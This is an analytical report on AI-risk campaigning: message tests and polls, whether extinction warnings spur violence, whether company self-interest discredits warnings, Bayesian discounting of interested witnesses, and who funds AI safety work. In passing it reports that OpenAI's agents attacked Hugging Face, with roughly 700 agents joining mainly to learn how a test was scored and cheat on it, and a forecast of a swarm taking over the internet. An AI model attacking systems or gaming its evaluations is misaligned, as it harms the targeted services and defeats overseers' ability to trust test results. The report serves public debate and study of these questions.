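People who believe a warning may still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that extinction is the wrong subject for a mass campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who wrote it, come from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the consultancy Blue State. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want stronger regulation, so their disagreement with other AI safety campaigners is about tactics.

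They gave three psychological reasons. People reminded of their own death tend to become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. Most people also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to them. Finally, people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and a parent can relate to losing a child who confided in a chatbot more easily than to a takeover by superintelligence.

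An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, using a method called maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Having to choose stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

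The ranking is good evidence about those 18 messages but weaker evidence for the three psychological reasons. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they ranked above those about existential risk. One poor message could also heavily affect a theme's average. The mental health theme scored lower because of a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. The ranking also didn't measure whether the messages led people to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

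A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the results. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

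The extinction message came last in both countries, while the jobs message did much better in the American test than in the British one. Both groups of researchers were working for campaigners. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could use immediately. Both groups therefore had an interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

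The forum post also compares a London protest by PauseAI, which drew about 300 people, with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in one Pennsylvania town. The comparison is poor because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. The march was also only partly about extinction. According to PauseAI UK, half of those represented came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. This suggests that the two causes can recruit together.

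Besides running mass campaigns, advocates can change policy by lobbying legislators directly. According to the same post, a team of three at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A message that doesn't persuade most voters may still persuade a legislator who has an hour to hear the argument.

### The polls after September 2026

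The message tests were run before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the surge of attention that followed. In the weeks after he resigned, David Shor, whose firm Blue Rose Research polls US voters, reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. Shor also reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", and 80% thought the same of widespread job losses in the next five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after being reminded of the risk from China. Another national poll from the same period found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

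The wording makes the 64% hard to interpret. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably call it likely that AI "could" pose a threat, and so could somebody who expects extinction within the decade. A figure that combines slowing AI with stopping it hides a similar difference, because companies could slow down a little without stopping.

Differences in question wording may also explain a conflict between earlier figures. According to the forum post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote in November 2025 that this concern was holding steady at around 60%. Either trend could be misleading if the pollsters changed the question between surveys.

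Shor's figures don't settle whether the threat of extinction mobilises people. Coxon's warning of death reached an enormous audience and AI's salience jumped, but the thread came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and within a week Amodei, Altman and Trump had all joined the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to respond to vivid, recent examples, such as the attack. The jump therefore fits their theory that extinction doesn't mobilise people about as well as it fits the opposite view. An experiment could help to separate the two by showing some people only Coxon's warning and others only an account of the attack.

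The rank of 22nd also shows why majority support so often fails to produce laws. Politicians lose very little by ignoring a view that most voters hold but few vote on. Trippenbach and colleagues make this argument, and point out that lobbyists have the most influence on subjects the public isn't watching.

### Whether the messenger matters

Journalists who write profiles assume that readers care who is giving the warning. To test this, researchers would have to show the same warning to several groups of people and attribute it to a founder for one group, a scientist for another and an ordinary employee for a third. They could also tell half of each group about the speaker's financial interests. None of the studies above did this, so none measured the effect of a profile.

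The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys give some hints about which warnings change opinion most. In April 2023 an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time raised readers' average estimate of the risk by 11 points, while another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. The two pieces differed in authorship, argument and wording. Items from outlets that participants trusted also tended to have more effect, and the group suggested that well-known speakers may have helped.

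Readers of the group's first results disagreed about whether the speaker made a difference. A CNN video that featured Stephen Hawking had done especially well, and one reader credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes only the speaker.

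*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read stories about either individual victims of AI or statistics. All the stories raised concern. But a profile of Geoffrey Hinton or Coxon is about someone giving a warning, and readers may respond quite differently to that person than to a victim.

### Whether alarming rhetoric encourages violence

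Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier that year he had posted online about death, destiny and existential risk from AI. He had also reportedly written 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist". The name refers to a war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

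These reports are good evidence that the suspect took the extinction argument seriously, which makes it a plausible motive. They don't establish that it was his motive, or which warnings influenced him. Transformer's reporter suggests that a radicalised young man who expected everyone to die might see arson as the lesser evil, but the article doesn't quote the suspect giving that reason.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People who worked on AI were generally quick to condemn it too. Much of the public approval came from elsewhere, including Instagram users who joked about the attack or asked how to pay the suspect's bail. Transformer compares them to people who celebrated the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. Hostility to rich executives could therefore have contributed to this approval,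 whether or not the suspect shared it.

Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people for shooting at the same house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Attributing both incidents to extinction warnings would require evidence about the motive for the shooting.

If the allegations are true, the attack shows that somebody who accepts the argument that AI might kill everyone may turn to violence. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, or whether he would have attacked somebody else for another reason. Millions of people had heard the warnings, and a single attacker among them is consistent with the warnings slightly raising the risk of violence or having no effect on it. To find out which, researchers would need to count attacks over many years and compare AI with other industries that face angry campaigns.

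Transformer makes a rough comparison with climate change. Decades of warnings about a threat to civilisation have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The article suggests that political organising may give angry people an alternative to violence. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because climate campaigners usually describe damage over decades from thousands of sources, while some AI campaigners describe everyone's death within years, caused by a few companies with famous leaders.

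The chance that one listener will commit a crime is not a good reason to keep a true warning from everybody else. Some wording is still easy to criticise. John Sherman, a video producer turned campaigner, said on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". After clips of the remark surfaced, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman, whom it had hired as its director of public engagement a little over two weeks earlier. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public's reasonable reaction to learning of the risk would be to shut AI down.

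## Whether self-interest discredits a warning

According to Mint, Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation thread that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Many commentators thought it was one. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (October 2026) calls it bizarre that an industry can present AI as essential and inevitable while saying it has a significant chance of killing everyone within two or three years.

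The company heads who give these warnings sell AI, so it is reasonable to ask what they gain. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists three common answers and argues that all of them are "clearly false". Each answer is an accusation with four steps: a warning has some effect on the public, the company gains from that effect, its leaders give the warning in order to gain, and so the danger is invented or exaggerated. The accusations differ in the first two steps.

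| Accusation | Effect of the warning | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | People conclude that AI must be very powerful | Investors and customers |
| Distraction | Attention moves from present harms to future ones | Fewer rules about the harms its products do now |
| Shutting out rivals | Governments restrict who may build advanced AI | Less competition |

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. People who sell smoke alarms gain from warning customers about house fires, but the warning is still true.

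### Danger as advertising

"Doomsaying is great marketing," according to an article in Undark, a science magazine, because people who hear that AI could end human existence will also fear being left behind if their business, agency or classroom doesn't use it. This works even on buyers who don't believe AI will cause extinction, as long as they believe their competitors are about to get a powerful tool.

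Writers on the right and left both argue that AI companies gain from talk of doom. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026), from a conservative American site, lists five things that "AI oligarchs" get from it, with hype first. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, from the left, compares the companies to weapons makers and cult leaders who profited from predicting the apocalypse. It adds that a slowdown could give some AI companies more time to increase profits before selling shares to the public. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar complaint from inside the industry, accusing a few entrepreneurs of using the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors.

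The advertising effect is plausible, and Andrew Marantz noticed that Sam Altman's fears helped OpenAI recruit. The size of the effect is much harder to establish, because AI models improved quickly during the same years their makers were issuing warnings. Investors may have been paying for what the models could do.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* makes a subtler version of the accusation. It argues that insiders who warn about AI but keep building it want the public to accept it as inevitable and to ask how it should be built rather than whether. This would explain why so many of them stay in their jobs. But the article also says that these insiders overwhelmingly don't want AI development halted or slowed, and the claim about slowing is hard to maintain. The more than 1,100 employees who signed the July letter wanted tools to pace development, and Dario Amodei has since called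 for a slowdown.

### Danger as a distraction

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the most developed case for distraction as a motive. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette executives who met at a New York hotel in December 1953. They decided to keep asking for more research rather than fight the evidence against smoking directly. Other industries, including social media, copied them. He argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which make the documented ones look small.

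His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

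The sequence fits his theory, but it would also fit an official who had come to believe the warning and separately worried about burdening European companies. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan among executives is unlikely. He suggests they saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead.

He also points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium stopped work themselves. That is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, who founded xAI that year. It hardly applies to the largest developers, because the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft never signed the letter.

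Kayser-Bril's comparison with nuclear power may even help the other side. He writes that the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. If companies with a dangerous product normally play down the danger, AI companies that play it up are either using a new trick or have something unusual to report, and the comparison can't show which.

The Contrarian argues that talk of superintelligence can shield its makers from blame even if nobody is lying. It borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for something that lets people pass on the blame until nobody is responsible. In its view, discussing what a superintelligence might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* makes a similar argument. It allows that existential risk deserves some attention, but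 says apocalyptic fantasies are useful to anyone who opposes proven ways of dealing with disruptive technology.

If warnings of catastrophe were meant to distract people from AI's present harms, they have not clearly succeeded. Experiments have found no reliable fall in people's concern about those harms after they read about catastrophe. The Contrarian itself calls the latest wave of alarm good news in one respect, because more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation and states and cities were taking new action.

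### Danger as a reason for rules

According to Alexander, regulatory capture is the most popular of the three accusations. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* makes it from the right, arguing that Amodei's plan for slowing down would impose compliance costs that smaller companies could not pay, leaving the market to a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies that raced ahead without restrictions would "pull the ladder up behind them". On the left, Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation.

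The argument about costs is economically sound. If outside evaluation cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on evaluation, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might happily pay if the rule removed a competitor.

But the result depends on how the rule is written. A law that covered only the most powerful models would exempt the small company. A limit on the pace of progress would mostly constrain the leading company, which in September 2026 was arguably Anthropic.

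The Dossier also objects that the outside evaluators would be like-minded members of the same AI safety circle. PJ Media suspects that companies want to be able to defend themselves against lawsuits over misuse of their models by showing that they followed the government's rules. Both concerns are worth raising about a particular bill. So far, though, alarm about AI seems to have increased demand for legal liability. On his blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an observer of a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents who came away thinking that every senator there wanted much harsher liability for developers.

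The distraction and capture accusations are in tension, because Kayser-Bril thinks the companies wanted voluntary rules, while The Dossier says they want compulsory ones. Both accusations might be true, since a company could want weak rules on discrimination and strict rules on advanced models. But evidence that a company got voluntary rules can't support the claim that it wanted compulsory ones.

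### Researchers without company ties

Alexander's first reply is that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He relies mainly on a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, by the research group AI Impacts. Since 2016, the group has asked people who publish at top AI venues about the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the fourth round the largest such survey at the time, which can't be right, because the group's 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

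AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

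| What researchers answered | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, average 18% |
| Put that chance at 10% or more | 51% |
| Put that chance at 25% or more | 26% |
| Want more AI safety research | 72% |
| Most optimistic about the next five years if AI develops faster / at its current pace / more slowly | 34% / 29% / 34% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information | 83% |
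| Substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |

These answers count against the idea that company heads invented the fear, since Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is close to a typical researcher's. They count almost as much against Amodei's proposal, since as many researchers preferred a faster pace as a slower one.

The low response rate could have skewed the results, because worried people may be more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, to attract people with no special interest. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was 5%, the same as for everyone. This is good evidence that a few committed activists did not produce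 the result, at least in 2023.

Grace is less convincing about funders. She argues that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please donors. But a suspicious reader could reply that money would also be easy to find if the donors liked the results.

The survey can't show how accurate anybody's estimate is. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. Their answers shifted by 56 years with the wording, so they are not precise forecasts. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though AI Impacts criticises that survey for its 4% response rate.

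Press coverage has also sometimes simplified the survey question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment. In that round of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the team asked.

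"Just as concerned" is somewhat too strong a description of these figures. In 2023 academics and people in industry both gave medians of at least 5%, but the two medians may have differed. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

Alexander is also careless about the most famous people he cites. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, two sentences after describing how Hinton left Google. He also writes that Bengio said he "regretted his life's work", which is very close to Cade Metz's paraphrase of Hinton. Alexander's point about Bengio's independence still stands, and Hinton no longer has an employer to promote.

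### People who gave up money

Former employees are useful witnesses because some of them risked money to be free to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He had been there for four months. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said, and he argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. This partly answers Defector's question about whether he gave back the money he made there. Alexander's guess that he gave up millions of dollars remains unconfirmed. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, so a full account of his interests would include any OpenAI shares he kept.

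Coxon left two months early, which is strong evidence against the theory that he was advertising his employer. This is evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong.

### Warnings from before the companies

Alexander's second reply is that several leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about AI risk and strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed at the time, and Amodei did not work in technology.

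By July 2017 Amodei was an OpenAI employee working on safety in a team of two. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

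Amodei's 2026 essay therefore repeats an idea he had held for at least nine years, so it's very unlikely that he came up with it to protect Anthropic's lead. But someone can believe in a danger for years and still begin talking about it more loudly, or propose a more convenient remedy, once they have a business to protect.

An early start also has a drawback that Alexander doesn't discuss. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 is less likely to be warning for money, but may be more likely to keep warning regardless of what the latest tests find.

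### What alarm costs

Alexander's third reply is that these would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. Frightening people about your own product has drawbacks, since few industries would want the public to favour suspending their main work. In a poll of 2,100 American adults conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, 48% favoured pausing the development of advanced AI and 31% favoured continuing, according to Kommersant's *Politico*.

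Kommersant also reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Postponing a share sale delays a lot of money, but companies also postpone sales for ordinary commercial reasons, and Anthropic kept preparing its own. Companies also risk losing staff. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

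A joint slowdown also carries a legal risk, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. An exemption would remove that risk, but companies hoping to form a cartel would ask for the same exemption.

The costs count most against the advertising theory, in which alarm is supposed to bring in money fairly soon. They count less against regulatory capture, because a company might accept a bad year in return for a decade without competitors.

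Mowshowitz argues that companies using extinction as marketing would not silence the employees most eager to talk about it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk and broadly agrees with Coxon, published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that most such interviews are with former employees, because companies discourage current staff from discussing the subject. The pressure is mainly cultural, but some staff also lack permission, especially at Anthropic.

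*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that only one of the first 12 people in the series had worked at Anthropic, and that he had left. That fits the claim that Anthropic restricts what its employees say in public. But Evan Hubinger and two colleagues publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs there. Companies in every industry like to control who speaks for them, so a company could want its chief executive to warn the public and its engineers to keep quiet. The restrictions make a coordinated campaign of alarm less likely, but they don't rule out a carefully managed one.

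### What survives of the accusations

Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the idea that company leaders made up the danger, but it is a much weaker response to critics who accept that those leaders are sincere.

The Contrarian is such a critic. It concedes that there are plenty of true believers with impressive credentials, but argues that their view became the industry's standard partly because it was good for business. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose ten sincere founders hold ten different opinions about AI, and investors prefer the one who thinks it will be powerful enough to end the world. A few years later that founder runs the biggest company and appears on television, and the public hears an opinion that is sincere but became prominent because investors favored it. The survey limits how much this can explain, because many academics share the opinion, but investors'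 preferences could still explain which people became famous for it.

A sincere warning can also lead to self-serving rules. Amodei may believe every word of his essay and still think, when companies negotiate safety standards, that the ones Anthropic already meets are the most sensible. Readers can check for this by looking at which companies a proposal covers, who chooses the evaluators, and whether it protects anyone from lawsuits. A critic can show that a proposal is self-serving without proving anything about Amodei's motives, so a supporter can't answer the criticism by pointing out that he was worried in 2013.

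### Rejecting a claim and discounting a witness

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false purely by where it came from, as in "Amodei profits from AI, so AI is safe." But it isn't a fallacy to give less weight to someone's word because they have a stake, and courts and medical journals routinely do so.

The more a listener has to take on trust, the more the speaker's interests matter. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Other people can examine findings like these, and Amodei's finances have no bearing on them. But his forecast that a similar swarm might take over the internet within 6–12 months rests partly on his judgement and on what he has seen inside Anthropic,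 so his interests are relevant.

The opposite mistake is to accept a claim because of its source. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger, on the assumption that people who make the technology must know best. It describes a *Newsnight* presenter who could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate reasonable. Building AI gives people relevant knowledge, but it doesn't make them experts on everything that would have to happen for AI to cause human extinction.

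### How much to discount

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change somebody's mind. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance of danger for every nine of safety, a probability of 10%. The rule is:

odds after the warning = odds before × (probability of a warning if there is danger ÷ probability of a warning if there is none)

Suppose the odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and a disinterested witness would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. A warning from this witness is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

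A witness who gains from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.75 if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.2, so the warning moves the odds that the danger is real from 1:9 to 1.2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 12%.

It may be easier to picture 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Witness | Warnings about the 100 dangerous ones | Warnings about the 900 safe ones | Share of warnings that are right |
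|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80 | 180 | 80 of 260, about 31% |
| Interested | 90 | 675 | 90 of 765, about 12% |

The interested witness misses fewer dangers but raises so many false alarms that a warning lifts the probability of danger only slightly above 10%. If the witness were equally likely to warn about a safe technology and a dangerous one, the probability would stay at 10%. It could fall only if the witness were more likely to warn about the safe one, and self-interest alone gives nobody a reason to do that. Self-interest therefore weakens a warning as evidence of danger without making it evidence of safety.

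The numbers are invented, and most of the argument about Amodei, Altman and Musk is about the 0.75. A reader who finds Alexander's evidence persuasive might think a company head would warn about only 45% of safe technologies, which would make the ratio 2 and the probability about 18%. A reader who thinks long-standing believers would warn regardless should stay close to 10%.

Extra witnesses help only if they are independent. Two disinterested witnesses who reached their conclusions separately would raise the probability from 10% to 64%, but if the second is repeating the first, it stays at 31%. Talking Points Memo observes that rationalists (a movement devoted to clearer reasoning), longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and effective altruists are everywhere among both AI's developers and those warning about it. Ten warnings from people who read the same books and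 attend the same parties may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The answers of survey respondents who had barely thought about the subject are therefore more valuable than their modest 5% suggests.

### People who profit from reassurance

The same rule applies to people who say there is little to fear. Jensen Huang, who told President Trump that there was too much alarm, sells the chips that AI companies need. Suppose a chip seller would offer reassurance about 95% of safe technologies and 80% of dangerous ones. That reassurance should lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 8.6%, while the disinterested witness's would lower it to 2.7%.

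If that chip seller gave a warning instead, it would be much stronger evidence, because people's words carry most weight when they go against their interests. The seller would warn about 20% of dangerous technologies and 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 4, so the probability would rise to 31%, as it does for the disinterested witness.

*The Psychology of AI Doom* attributes some of the fear of AI to scientists' and developers' incentives, but it comes from a company that teaches people to build AI and benefits when more people want to learn. Campaigners against present harms also have a stake, since groups such as AlgorithmWatch compete with AI safety groups for attention. None of this refutes what they say about the companies.

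Portfolio notes that the median expert in a separate forecasting panel expects far less progress than the heads of leading AI laboratories do. This gap is another reason for the public to seek opinions from outside the industry, including from people who doubt the danger.

Alexander fails to apply his own standard to Yann LeCun. He mentions in a single parenthesis that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, leaving readers to connect the two. But LeCun's self-interest doesn't prove him wrong, just as Amodei's doesn't prove Amodei wrong. LeCun was already running Facebook's AI lab in 2014, when people from the company tried to talk Musk out of his fears. That job gave him a stake too, but his present company can't explain what he thought then.

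## How founders' fortunes pay for AI safety work

A few technology founders pay for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic AI risk. Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how this funding grew from a small group of private donors in the early 2000s into a field with one dominant grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Critics object that people with shares in AI companies are paying for the scrutiny of those companies, and Coefficient answers that hardly anyone else would have paid for it.

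### From a Facebook fortune to an investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to help investigate. Redwood's part of the work depended on money that originally came from Facebook.

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. In late 2025 Forbes India put his personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple rely on Coefficient to find and recommend grants. Tuna chairs Coefficient and meets weekly with its chief executive, Alexander Berger.

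Donors have the most influence at this stage because they choose the causes. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller causes. It also declined to fund research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, which some Open Philanthropy staff had wanted to explore. Open Philanthropy acknowledged at the time that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. Until Good Ventures reopened the subject in 2025, this research could not get money from the field's largest funder.

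At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker investigates each proposal. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Speed makes sense to people who expect powerful AI within a few years, but requiring fewer approvals also leaves fewer chances to spot a bad idea or a conflict of interest.

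Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. They also encourage grantees to propose larger budgets, and they help create organisations they think should exist. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports a new alignment research group called Resolution. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". A laboratory that gets most of its budget from one source would find it hard to refuse that treatment.

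Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct the investigation. Donors have little direct control over what researchers like him find, but researchers know who will decide on their next grant, and they may avoid a subject without anyone asking them to.

### The other donors

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. Galef (2015) announced the gift on the institute's website in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. According to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute planned to fund 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control. Open Philanthropy also contributed money.

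Campos and Schiff also say Musk and other backers donated $1 billion to OpenAI that year. The backers had pledged that sum rather than paid it, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Many totals for AI safety funding mix pledges with payments.

Jaan Tallinn shares the decisions about his money. Twelve "recommenders" took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that they and Tallinn each estimated the marginal utility of grants, meaning how much good a little more money would do at each organisation. For example, the first $100,000 might pay a small group's only researcher, while the tenth $100,000 might do more good elsewhere.

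The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million in that round and estimates $20–40 million for 2026. Tallinn still has more influence than any single recommender. His estimates enter the calculation, and for the 2026 round he also gave guidance on priorities.

Jaan Tallinn has described his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. It concedes that SaferAI's downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that the arrangement itself is the problem. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the chapter with Schiff, founded SaferAI, so he has both inside knowledge of the sector and a stake in it.

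Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made his main gift all at once, giving cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, values the gift at $665.8 million, though the institute may have received less because selling a large holding tends to push the price down. The institute calls the gift "large and unconditional" and uses part of it as an endowment. A donor who gives all the money upfront and without conditions can't later threaten to withhold it.

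Sam Bankman-Fried's money shows the opposite danger. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation promised grants through its Future Fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that when FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits lost grants they had counted on and faced demands to return money already received. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. Campos and Schiff use the scandal as their main example of what can happen to a movement that depends on a few rich people.

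Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has lasted longer and grown much larger. Open Philanthropy had granted about $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, although Berger warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

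Coefficient has been trying to attract other donors, who supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. Much of the outside money has gone to causes such as global health and reducing lead poisoning, so AI safety groups probably depend on Good Ventures even more than Coefficient's grantees do on average.

Anthropic's founders may soon overtake all other funders. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In February 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. At November's share sale it was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

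The founders haven't promised this money to AI safety. Global health and animal welfare groups are hoping for some of it. Many Anthropic employees may also become large donors, but they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Anthropic has separately committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund that the company will own. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the investor David Sacks questioned whether the fund would serve the public good.

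### The Anthropic stake

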